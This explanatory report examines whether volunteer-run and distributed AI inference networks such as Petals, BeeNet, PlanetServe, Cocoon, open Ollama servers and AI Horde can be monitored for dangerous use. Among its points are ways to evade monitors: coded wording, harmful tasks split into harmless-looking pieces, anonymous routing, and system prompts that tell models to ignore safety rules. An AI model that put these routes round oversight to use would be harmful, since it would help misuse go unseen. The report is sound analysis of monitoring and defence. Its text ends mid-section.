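# Can distributed and volunteer-run AI inference networks be monitored for dangerous use?

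## What monitoring an AI network requires

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a request, such as a user's prompt. Most people use a model through the company that made it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and Anthropic runs Claude on machines they own or rent. Neither company releases the parameters of its leading models, the billions of numbers anyone else would need to run them.

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families are examples. The larger models need more memory than a home computer has, and many people have no suitable graphics card, so several projects pool the hardware of people who have one. A node is a computer that does inference for others in such a network, and a client is the software that sends a user's request to the network. Many networks also have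 a coordinator, a central service that receives requests and hands them to nodes. In other networks, clients find nodes themselves. Some nodes belong to volunteers and some to strangers who earn money from them.

A distributed or volunteer-run inference network may have no single company that sees every request. Whether anyone could still notice dangerous use depends on how much of a hosting company's monitoring would work when the machines have many owners.

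### How a company monitors a model that it hosts

A host's machines must process the prompt in readable form, so the host can keep a copy. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and that it keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum retention period for the company's most capable models, with a temporary exception for eligible business customers. When automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

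Nobody could read all of this, so classifiers sort it first. A classifier is a smaller AI system that outputs only a judgement, such as the probability that an exchange is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All traffic is screened by a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. Suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together because testers had got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and an answer in that code looks harmless by itself.

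Providers respond to flagged requests in different ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, goes to a less capable model if it trips the classifier. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes blocking responses, having people review them where needed, and suspending accounts. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers may read flagged text, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. In serious cases, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators establish what a user was doing, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and, when relevant, share their findings with governments.

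Monitoring requires being able to see a request, judge whether it is dangerous, link it to a person, and act on it. A host can do all four within one organisation. In a distributed network, these abilities may be split among different people, or nobody may have them. A volunteer's node may process a prompt whose author the volunteer cannot identify. An internet provider may know which household sent some data but not what the data contained. A coordinator may ban an account, but the user may open another or move to a fork (a changed copy of the software that other people run under their own rules).

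Hosts themselves have these abilities only in part, and linking is often weak. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Tracing misuse to an account can also lead to a victim instead of the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Hosts also don't notice everything that passes through their machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that the company began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. And attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's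 *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each host sees only part of that work.

### What counts as dangerous use

Dangerous use here means help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, child sexual abuse material, and large-scale fraud. It does not include insults, legal pornography, or questions that only sound alarming.

Companies that host AI models have documented attempts to misuse them. One group in Anthropic's threat report, which the company connects with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Cambodian group used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted activity in seven areas, including biological misuse. Anthropic's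 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. These cases and tests all involve hosted models, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often such requests occur in a volunteer network.

Child sexual abuse material is harmful in itself, so nobody has to guess what the user plans to do with it. When requests involve cyberattacks, weapons or fraud, the harm usually depends on what somebody does with the answers. The law requires model providers to report child sexual abuse material. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps flagged images even where it otherwise keeps no customer data.

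### Why one request seldom shows intent

Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic cites both examples to explain why its biology classifier is hard to design. In computer security, a program's maintainer and an attacker can send the same request to find its flaws. Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards obtained a set of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic judged this to be routine defensive work. It also found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

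Users can also divide a harmful task into pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies these decomposition attacks using harmful goals split into three to thirteen sub-requests, typically seven, none of which achieves the goal alone. In one example, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as email) drafts a phishing message at the 14th message of the exchange, commits to sending it at the 25th, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at the 68th. The monitors in this study could read the whole exchange. The better ones scored 0.95 at separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors did poorly at raising the first flag between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal, when a flag is most useful.

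*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one. It contains 1,000 synthetic sequences of actions in areas such as cybersecurity and politics, and each early step looks defensible by itself. Human annotators reached an average F1 score of 0.907 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score). The large language model GPT-5-mini, which had also generated the sequences, reached 0.852. Three small safety classifiers from the Qwen3Guard family scored between 0.18 and 0.26. That gap matters for volunteer networks because small classifiers are the easiest monitors to run beside the model on a home computer.

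Some patterns of misuse appear only across many requests or accounts. For example, a user may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic gives this example to justify storing data for 30 days. Many of its business customers found that storage hard to accept, especially in industries where rules restrict who may see certain records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, automated systems analyse a rolling window of it, and the customer's staff receive the flags. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August 2026, in which automated systems look across related interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected misuse.

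Both designs need one place where a user's requests come together. If a network sends successive requests to different nodes, a node operator who reads every prompt that arrives might still see only one harmless-looking piece out of seven.

### Addresses, encryption and trusted hardware

Linking a request to a person often starts with an IP address, the number used to deliver data to the right place on the internet. A computer that contacts another directly must disclose an address to receive a reply. Internet providers assign addresses to their customers and often keep records of who had each address and when. These records link an address to a subscription, but a family, café or university may share that subscription, so identifying who sent the request requires other evidence. A virtual private network, a service that forwards traffic for its customers, replaces their addresses with its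 own.

Encryption in transit scrambles data on its way between two computers. The usual standard is TLS, which web browsers use for secure pages. The two computers agree on secret keys, so an internet provider along the route can see which addresses exchange data, when and how much, but cannot read the content. The receiving computer then decrypts the data. If a client sends a prompt over TLS to a coordinator, which forwards it over TLS to a node, the coordinator and the node ordinarily both hold the prompt in readable form.

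Onion routing hides who is communicating with whom. Tor, the best-known system of this kind, sends traffic through a chain of relays, normally three, run mostly by volunteers. The user's software picks the relays and encrypts the message in three layers, and each relay removes one. The first relay has the user's address but not the destination's, the middle relay has only the addresses of the other two relays, and the last relay has the destination's address but not the user's. The destination receives the last relay's address instead of the user's. Someone who reaches an AI node through Tor hides their address from the node's operator, which makes their prompts harder to link to them, but the node receives each prompt in full and the operator can still read it.

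A trusted execution environment can prevent a node's owner from reading the prompts that the node answers. It is a part of the processor that keeps data unreadable to the rest of the machine, including software the owner controls. A remote client can check what is running inside through a process called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the protected program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The client verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches the program it expects. If both checks pass, the client sends the prompt, encrypted so that only that program can decrypt it. The client still has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken several such designs, some through physical access to the machine, which a node's owner always has. Attestation could also help with monitoring, because the signed proof could show that the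 program includes a safety classifier.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even where someone can read every request, judging runs into a problem of arithmetic. Let the base rate *b* be the share of all requests that are dangerous. Let recall *r* be the share of dangerous requests that a classifier flags, and let the false-positive rate *f* be the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Correct flags then make up *br* of all requests, and false flags make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are in fact dangerous, is

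precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous, so *b* is 0.01%, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, so precision is 0.9%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, only 90 can be false, which requires a false-positive rate of 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the same formula to show that precision approaches zero as the event becomes rarer, even when accuracy is high.

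Published systems span much of this range. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and that the newer system flags 0.05%. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000,000 requests, again assuming 90% recall.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags | Precision |
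|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | limit set by Pramod and colleagues | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | worked example | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | Anthropic's first classifiers | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | newer system of Cunningham and colleagues | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | half of all flags correct | about 90 | 50% |

The 15% is probably too high for a volunteer network. The 0.05% comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, where it is the share of harmless queries that a system for one narrow field of weapons refused in one month of traffic to a single model. A classifier that also had to cover fraud and hacking would receive many more borderline requests. The 90% recall is an assumption carried over from the example.

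*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests systems that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector with a respectable ranking score of 0.879 (1 is perfect) raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained an attack. When 0.1% did, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. The type of harmless traffic also matters. Several detectors flagged harmless runs more often when they resembled attacks, so a network popular with security researchers would produce more false alerts than one used mostly for writing stories.

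The problem is milder when a larger share of queries is malicious. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% are. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones would then have a precision of 44%, meaning that 44% of the queries it flags are malicious. But one of the two studies used to support the 8% figure measured toxic language, a far wider category than weapons, attacks, fraud and child abuse.

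A second check of the flagged requests can raise precision. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 10,089 flagged requests in the worked example, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones would remain, a precision of 45%. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same ambiguous requests, so the gain would be smaller.

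The precision a monitor needs depends on how much harm a missed request could do and what happens after a flag. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 and accepted many false positives, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Users whose harmless questions were blocked still got answers from a weaker model, and in August 2026 the company announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. A false flag does more damage if it leads a stranger to read someone's conversation or report them to the police. In the worked example, about 111 flags are wrong for every one that is right. The ratio is no better for a small operator, since a volunteer whose node handled 10,000 such requests could expect one dangerous request and about 100 false flags.

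## How the networks are built and who can see a prompt

Volunteers can screen requests only if the requests reach their machines in readable form. Some networks send the machine the whole prompt, while others send hidden states from partway through a model or an encrypted message that the machine's owner cannot open. Many people have also left private AI servers open to the internet, and strangers can use them without joining a network.

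### One node answers the whole request

In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator hands each request to a single node. AI Horde, a volunteer network with its own filters, works this way, as does BeeNet, which pays graphics card owners in credits for running models. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes rules for such a network, which it calls the Open Inference Market, and presents BeeNet as an early example.

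The design has five roles. A requester submits a job, and a gateway (the coordinator) finds a machine for it. A worker (a node) runs the model. An auditor checks some of the results to catch workers that cheat, for instance by running a smaller model than the requester paid for. A settler releases the payment after a waiting period. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and BeeNet's operator runs the audits itself.

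Suppose a user wants a document translated. The client sends the gateway the text along with the model's name, a deadline, a maximum price and a data tier, which determines whose machines may process the text. The gateway picks a node that already has the model loaded and can meet the deadline and price. It signs a record of the agreement, including a fingerprint of the input, and sends the job. The job reaches the node through an outgoing connection that the node keeps open to a relay, so the owner doesn't have to open the home network to incoming traffic. The node runs the model on the readable text and returns a signed answer. The gateway and node then both sign a receipt, which in BeeNet contains only fingerprints.

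Lin and Zhang acknowledge that the owner of an ordinary outside node can read the prompts it receives. An owner might even resell them. The data tiers are meant to limit this risk. Public-tier jobs go to outside nodes only if the requester has explicitly agreed. Sensitive jobs stay on devices that the requester trusts or on the operator's own machines. A confidential tier could open once trusted execution environments are mature enough.

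These tiers protect honest users, but they also reduce what volunteers could notice. Someone with a harmful request has an incentive to mark it as sensitive, because then no volunteer receives it. If the job runs on the operator's machines, the operator can still read the request.

The gateway can monitor use much better than any node can, because it receives jobs from all users and can link jobs from the same account. When an audit needs the original input, the service keeps it under restricted access until the waiting period ends (seven days in BeeNet), then deletes it. The gateway can also refuse to dispatch a job. Banning a user is harder because participants identify themselves with cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate new ones. Lin and Zhang want several operators to eventually accept the same receipts and rules, so that the network survives if one of them leaves. A user banned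 by one operator might then switch to another.

Payment affects who receives the prompts. At BeeNet's published prices, a node's owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A 350-watt card that serves one request at a time, at 100 tokens per second, uses about $0.078 of electricity per million tokens, so its owner loses money. If the card processes many requests together and reaches 400 tokens per second, the electricity costs $0.019, so Lin and Zhang want the gateway to concentrate jobs on nodes it can keep busy. The owner of a busy node would receive a large, mixed stream of strangers' prompts.

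It is unclear how much of BeeNet's work currently runs on strangers' computers. On 18 October 2026, Lin and Zhang sent the network 32 requests. All succeeded, but every experimental response was labelled as coming from the same cluster of RTX 4090 graphics cards. Most of their other information about BeeNet comes from its operator's web pages. Lin and Zhang have in mind a market for models that fit on one consumer graphics card and for work that can wait a few seconds, such as labelling data or summarising documents.

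### Several nodes share one model

Models too large for one such card can run on a layer-split network, in which several nodes each hold some of the layers. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these vectors, and the output of the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

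Petals showed in 2022 that this could work over the internet. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, used it to run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, enough to fill 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each. Compressing the parameters to 8 bits halved that to 22. A request goes through these steps:

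1. The client finds out which nodes hold which layers from a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines store jointly, so nobody has to run a central one.
2. It measures the delay to nearby nodes and picks the fastest chain that covers the whole model.
3. It converts the tokens into vectors on the user's own computer.
4. It sends the vectors to the nodes in the chain, and each node runs its layers.
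5. It uses the output of the final layers to compute the probabilities, chooses the next token and starts the next round.

No node receives the prompt as text or chooses the words of the answer. But Borzunov and colleagues warn that anyone who runs the model's first layers can recover the prompt's tokens from the vectors they receive. They advise people with sensitive data to use only nodes they trust or to set up a private network. The client also contacts the nodes directly, so their owners can learn its IP address unless it connects through a relay or a virtual private network.

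No participant can refuse a request on behalf of the whole network. A node's owner can stop serving, but the client treats this as a fault and looks for a replacement. It then sends the replacement all the intermediate numbers it had sent to the old node, so the request continues and another stranger has a copy of them.

Petals also had a chat website, which ran the client on a web server. Visitors sent their text to that server, which passed the vectors on to the nodes. Whoever runs such a site can read, filter and log the conversations much as a coordinator can, and the nodes receive the site's address instead of the visitor's. If most people reach a network through one such site, its operator can serve as something like a coordinator, even if the network has none.

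Petals' last release was in September 2023, according to a comparison by SwarmLLM, a newer competitor. The public network may still be running, since volunteers can keep using old software, but Petals now matters mainly as the template for later systems.

Parallax, from the company Gradient, chooses nodes differently from Petals. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARALLAX* that Petals wastes capacity because it has no overall plan and the slowest participants hold back the rest. Parallax first distributes the model's layers, keeping each copy of the model within one region and on as few nodes as possible, because sending data between nodes can take longer than the computation. For each request, it then looks for the fastest path through all the layers, which may combine nodes from different copies. The nodes update their speed measurements every one to two seconds.

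Both steps affect what a node's owner could observe. With fewer machines per copy of the model, each node runs a larger part of it. But the fastest path changes with the load, so one user's successive requests may go to different nodes, even when those requests are parts of one task.

Mesh LLM can run a model on the user's own computer, send the whole request to another node that has the model loaded, or split a large model between several nodes (McKelvey, 2026). If it sends the whole request, the other node's owner can read the prompt, as in BeeNet. In all three cases, the program that submits the request communicates only with the user's own computer, so the user may not notice when text is sent elsewhere.

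Mesh LLM has no central server for requests, although the project runs two relays for computers that cannot connect directly. People can set up private groups or join the public one, and the software controls which machines may join and which to trust. The admission rules could exclude a machine based on its identity or software version, but they do not cover the content of prompts.

SwarmLLM, an early-stage project under active development in September 2026, also splits models by layer. It encrypts traffic between nodes and advertises this as end-to-end encryption. The encryption hides the data from internet providers and from the relays that forward it, but not from the nodes that compute with it. The last node, for example, produces the answer before encrypting it for the user.

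SwarmLLM has two optional settings that give more protection, both off by default according to its manual. One converts tokens into vectors on the user's computer, as Petals does. The other keeps both the first and the last part of the model on the user's computer, so that no other machine handles readable text, but this adds roughly one network round trip per token. With the first setting off, the node that holds the first layers receives the tokens, which anyone with the model's public vocabulary can turn back into text. A separate private mode restricts a user's requests to their own group of devices.

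SwarmLLM can also pass requests on to 12 commercial providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, if the user supplies an account key. The provider's monitoring covers those requests but not requests for open-weight models on other people's nodes, even if the user types both into the same window. The code has an open-source licence, so anyone may publish a fork with different rules. According to the project, one developer directed and tested the work while Claude wrote the code. Building a rival network may therefore take far fewer people than it once did.

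The table compares published figures on size and speed. All come from the developers or, for Mesh LLM, from the company whose networking software it uses.

| System and date | Model and set-up | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2022 | 176 billion parameters on 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens per second | Test by Borzunov and colleagues |
| Petals, 2023 | 70 billion parameters; 180 billion parameters | Up to 6 and up to 4 tokens per second | Claim on Petals' download page |
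| Parallax, 2025 | Models up to tens of billions of parameters on volunteer nodes | Delay 1.66 times lower than in comparable systems, on average | Test by Tong and colleagues |
| Mesh LLM, July 2026 | Catalogue of more than 40 models, up to 235 billion parameters | None given | Description by McKelvey |
| SwarmLLM, September 2026 | 14 billion parameters on three machines on two continents | None given | Statement by SwarmLLM |
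| SwarmLLM, September 2026 | 7 billion parameters on one laptop, without other nodes | 27.3 tokens per second | Test by SwarmLLM |

Petals' measured speed was 0.83 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read, but one machine that kept loading BLOOM's layers from ordinary memory would have managed 0.18 at best. Distance was the main obstacle. With 12 simulated nodes, raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. Slow networks are poorly suited to AI agents that need thousands of steps, but they can still produce a short text or piece of code. SwarmLLM's laptop result does not measure the speed of a model shared over the internet.

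### Networks that hide the sender or the text

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that hides who sent a prompt. Each node that runs a model holds the whole model, so a single machine can answer a request. Fang and colleagues presented the paper at NSDI, a conference on networked systems, in May 2026.

A new user registers an address and a public key with a committee of trusted machines, run, for example, by university research teams. The committee's members sign a list of all active users, which every user can download. The new user's software picks three other users from this list and builds an onion-routed path through them. The last user on the path becomes a proxy, which exchanges messages with the model's node for the new user. The software repeats this until it has several proxies.

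To send a prompt, the client encrypts it and divides the encrypted text and the key into *n* pieces, any *k* of which are enough to restore both. In the tests, *n* was 4 and *k* was 3. The client divides the key using Shamir's secret sharing. When *k* is 3, the key can be thought of as the height of a parabola at zero, and each piece contains one other point on the parabola. Three points determine the parabola and so reveal the key, but with only two points, every height at zero remains possible. The pieces travel along different paths, and the proxies deliver them to the model's node, which reassembles the prompt. The answer returns through the proxies in the same way.

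In the default mode, the node's owner can read the prompt but has only the addresses of the proxies, which belong to other users. If an owner reported a dangerous prompt to the police along with those addresses, the report would point to people who had nothing to do with writing it. The committee and the other users know who has joined the network, but not who sent which prompt.

Fang and colleagues tested this protection in a simulated network of 10,000 machines, scoring anonymity from 0 to 1, where higher is better. With 5% of the machines under hostile control, PlanetServe scored 0.965 and ordinary onion routing scored 0.954. The difference is small, and the simulation does not show how well the design would withstand a determined investigator on the real internet.

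PlanetServe also sends later prompts from the same session to the same node, which can answer faster because it still has its earlier calculations in memory. The node's owner may be able to follow a harmful task over several prompts without knowing whose it is. The node that first receives a request may forward it to another that is less busy or has already processed a prompt with a similar beginning, and that node's owner can then read it too.

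The organisations that contribute models decide whether to refuse requests, and may set their own policies on who can use their models. The committee sends its own test prompts through the same anonymous paths, but only to check that nodes run the promised models. It does not inspect users' prompts, partly to protect privacy.

The prototype had only 16 nodes, which ran models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in a commercial cloud, with artificial delays to imitate the internet. Planning which node should answer cut response times by more than half. Preparing and decrypting the message pieces took less than a millisecond, excluding transmission time.

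An optional mode also hides the text from the node's owner by running the model in a trusted execution environment. In a test on Nvidia H100 processors, this protection raised the average delay by 1% or less. The owner can't screen prompts in this mode, but the attested program could if its developer included a filter.

The messaging company Telegram bases its whole network on such hardware. AlternativeTo's *Telegram launches Cocoon, a decentralized confidential AI network on TON Blockchain* (2025) reports that Cocoon lets people rent out unused graphics processors for toncoin, a cryptocurrency. App developers buy the computing power, and Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, promotes it as cheaper and more private than renting from Amazon or Microsoft. Telegram's undated web page for the project, *Cocoon*, presents the network as open to hardware owners and developers but doesn't give the number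 of nodes, users or requests, so the network's actual size is unknown.

Cocoon's customers are app developers, whose apps pass on users' prompts. Depending on how the developer built it, an app may be able to check a prompt before encrypting it, and the developer can close a user's account. The hardware owner can do neither. If the developer chooses not to check prompts, only a filter inside the attested program could stop a dangerous request.

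Trusted hardware does not rule out leaks. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) discusses a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. Such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three disconnections is more than their share, but three cases are too few to compare failure rates. Text may also leak through the software around the hardware, so the incident does not show that anyone broke the hardware itself.

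Large companies may soon face the same limits on monitoring. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. A company that cannot read prompts on its own machines would also have to build its checks into the attested program or the user's app.

### Servers that their owners left open

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran the study with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

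Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. About 36% appeared in only one observation. Roughly 23,000, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, and about 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. These 5,000 still far outnumber the 14 servers in the Petals test or the 16 nodes of PlanetServe.

Most of the models were modest in size, and the most common range, 8 to 14 billion parameters, was found on 26% of hosts. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families led every ranking. Over 48% of hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other services. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers could read such instructions only where a server disclosed them, so the true number may be higher.

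SentinelLABS calls these servers an "anonymous AI network", but they have no common client, coordinator, membership or terms of use. Their owners set them up separately and may not know that strangers can reach them. No one can set a rule or ban a user across all of them. An owner who keeps logs could read the prompts and see the addresses they came from, and could end the access by changing the setting back. But someone first has to tell the owner, which can be difficult. The researchers could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the classification method. Cloud companies can shut down a customer's server, but nobody has similar power over a computer in a private home.

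The survey also can't show how much misuse takes place, because a scan reveals only which models a server offers, not what people ask them. SentinelLABS infers the danger from the lack of passwords and monitoring, and from the owner paying for the electricity. These are good reasons to expect abuse, but they don't establish what share of requests is dangerous.

### Who can read, refuse and remove

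The table's address column assumes that the user isn't using a virtual private network or similar protection. "Refusing" means declining a request because of its content. The entries for Cocoon are based on its general design, since apps may handle text differently.

| Arrangement | Who can read the text | Who learns the user's address | Who can refuse a request | Who can remove a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
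| BeeNet, public tier | The coordinator and one node's owner | The coordinator | The coordinator, or the node's owner for that node | The coordinator, but the user can return with a new key |
| Petals | Owners of nodes with the first layers, by recovering it from vectors | Owners of the nodes in the chain | No one for the whole network | No one for the whole network |
| Mesh LLM, whole request sent to another node | That node's owner | That node's owner, unless a relay carries the request | That node's owner, for that node | Whoever controls admission to a private group; unclear for the public one |
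| SwarmLLM, default settings | The owner of the first node (prompt) and of the last (answer) | Owners of nodes that the client contacts directly | Each node's owner, for that node | No one for the whole public network |
| PlanetServe, default mode | Owners of the nodes that receive the request | The committee and other users, without a link to the prompt | Owners of the nodes that receive the request | The organisation behind a model, for that model |
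| PlanetServe, with trusted hardware | Only the attested program | The committee and other users, without a link to the prompt | The attested program, if it has a filter | The organisation behind a model, for that model |
| Cocoon | The attested program, and possibly the app's developer | The app's developer | The developer, or the attested program if it has a filter | The developer, for that app |
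| Open Ollama server | The server's owner | The server's owner | The server's owner | The server's owner, for that server |

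## How AI Horde filters requests on volunteers' computers

In most of the arrangements above, each operator decides whether to screen requests. AI Horde, which has run since 2022, has safeguards shared across the network, built mainly against child sexual abuse material. Its founder, who writes under the name Db0, has publicly described how they work and where they fall short.

### The coordinator and its volunteers

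AI Horde began as an image service named Stable Horde and merged with a text service, KoboldAI Horde, in February 2023. By early 2026, according to AI Horde's *Our Mission*, it had produced over 170 million images and answered more than 250 million text requests, all on volunteers' hardware. Haidra, a non-profit association registered in Luxembourg, runs the coordinator. NLnet's *AI Horde* lists a grant to the project from October 2023, with support from the European Commission.

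Anyone can use the network for free. Volunteers earn credits called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue and may not be sold. AI Horde's glossary distinguishes three kinds of user: those who log in through another online service, those who register a pseudonymous account without a login, and anonymous users, who all share a single key.

According to AI Horde's developer documentation, the client sends the coordinator a prompt and the name of a model. The coordinator checks the request, splits it into jobs (one for each image, for example) and puts them in a queue. Nodes request jobs when they have capacity. The node that takes a job receives the readable prompt and a job number, but no information about the user. It runs the model and reports back to the coordinator, where the client collects the result. Different nodes may take a user's successive jobs, so only the coordinator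 receives all of them.

AI Horde's traffic has shifted towards text, but its most elaborate safeguard works only on images. Db0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* (2023) gives totals of about 12 million images and 3.5 million texts a month, or roughly 400,000 and 120,000 a day. AI Horde now reports tens of thousands of images and hundreds of thousands of texts a day.

### From the prompt to the finished image

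The table lists the safeguards in the order they affect a request and shows whether each one makes it possible to see the request, judge it, link it to a person or act on it.

| Safeguard | Where it runs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter on prompts | Coordinator | Seeing, judging and acting |
| Log of flagged requests, with a flag on the account and IP address | Coordinator | Linking |
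| Temporary block on an IP address | Coordinator | Acting |
| Owner's own word lists | One node | Judging and acting, for that node only |
| Scan of each finished image | Image nodes | Seeing, judging and acting |
| Report of a blocked image | From the node to the coordinator | Linking, since the coordinator knows whose job it was |

The text filter is a large set of regular expressions, patterns that match particular words and combinations of words. Db0 explains in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* (2023) that every request has to pass this filter before a node can take the job. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and Stable Diffusion is the open-weight image model that most of the network's image nodes ran at the time. Some rules depend on the model. In January 2023, Db0 barred some ordinary words from requests to models made for sexual images, because these models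 were drifting towards unethical results even when nobody had asked for them.

By default, the coordinator rejects a prompt that the filter flags. AI Horde's *Latest news* announced in March 2023 that clients can instead have the coordinator remove or replace the references to children and pass on the altered prompt. This option was meant for apps that turn AI-written text into image prompts, where the user may not have chosen the words.

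Db0's *NSFW filter is back!* explains that the coordinator also logs each flagged request and flags the account and IP address that sent it. Db0 hoped the logging would deter people. Anonymous users all share one key, so the IP address is the only link to a person. The log may still hold useful evidence, since Db0 complained that people kept trying to make abuse images without hiding their addresses, even though the service recorded each failed attempt.

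The coordinator also temporarily blocks the address a rejected prompt came from, which can affect many innocent people who share that address. AI Horde's own bot on the chat service Discord sent requests for users on many different servers, all from the bot's address. When some of those users tried to make unethical images, the coordinator blocked the bot, and it stopped producing images for everyone. Db0's *New Discord Bot for the Stable Horde* calls this the "final straw" that led the project to replace the bot. The replacement was soon on 365 Discord servers, so a single block could have affected all of them.

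AI Horde restricts the use of virtual private networks because they hide users' internet addresses. In *Testing if images in my blogposts will appear on mastodon*, Db0 announced an exemption for people who support the project with monthly payments. A payment ties a bank account to a username, so supporters give up some anonymity and the project has another way to block them if they abuse the service.

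Node owners can add their own word lists. One of these, the censor list, triggers the node's filter for sexual images when a prompt contains a listed word. Owners can use the lists to keep material they find objectionable off their hardware, but this doesn't stop a user from getting the same image from another node.

After a node makes an image, a second AI model, CLIP, scans it before the user receives it. CLIP scores how strongly the image matches each word on a list. Some of the words relate to childhood and others to sex. The node blocks the image only if it finds both, so it still allows images of children that aren't sexual, and adult pornography. Suspicious wording in the prompt makes the check slightly stricter but does not block an image by itself. Db0 chose this approach so that one suspicious word would not block an otherwise harmless image.

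If an image fails the scan, the node deletes it and substitutes a warning image. According to *horde-safety*, the library that contains the scan, the node should then report the reason to the coordinator. *consts*, a reference for programmers, lists this as a separate job outcome from ordinary censorship. The node's owner doesn't know who requested the image, but the coordinator can match the job to an account and address. AI Horde's documentation also mentions human review as a further control, but doesn't explain who does it or which images they look at.

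Owners can switch off the filter for sexual images, but the official node software always checks for illegal ones. Because the code is open, an owner could remove this check, though the coordinator's text filter would still apply to the prompts.

### What the coordinator keeps and what nodes receive

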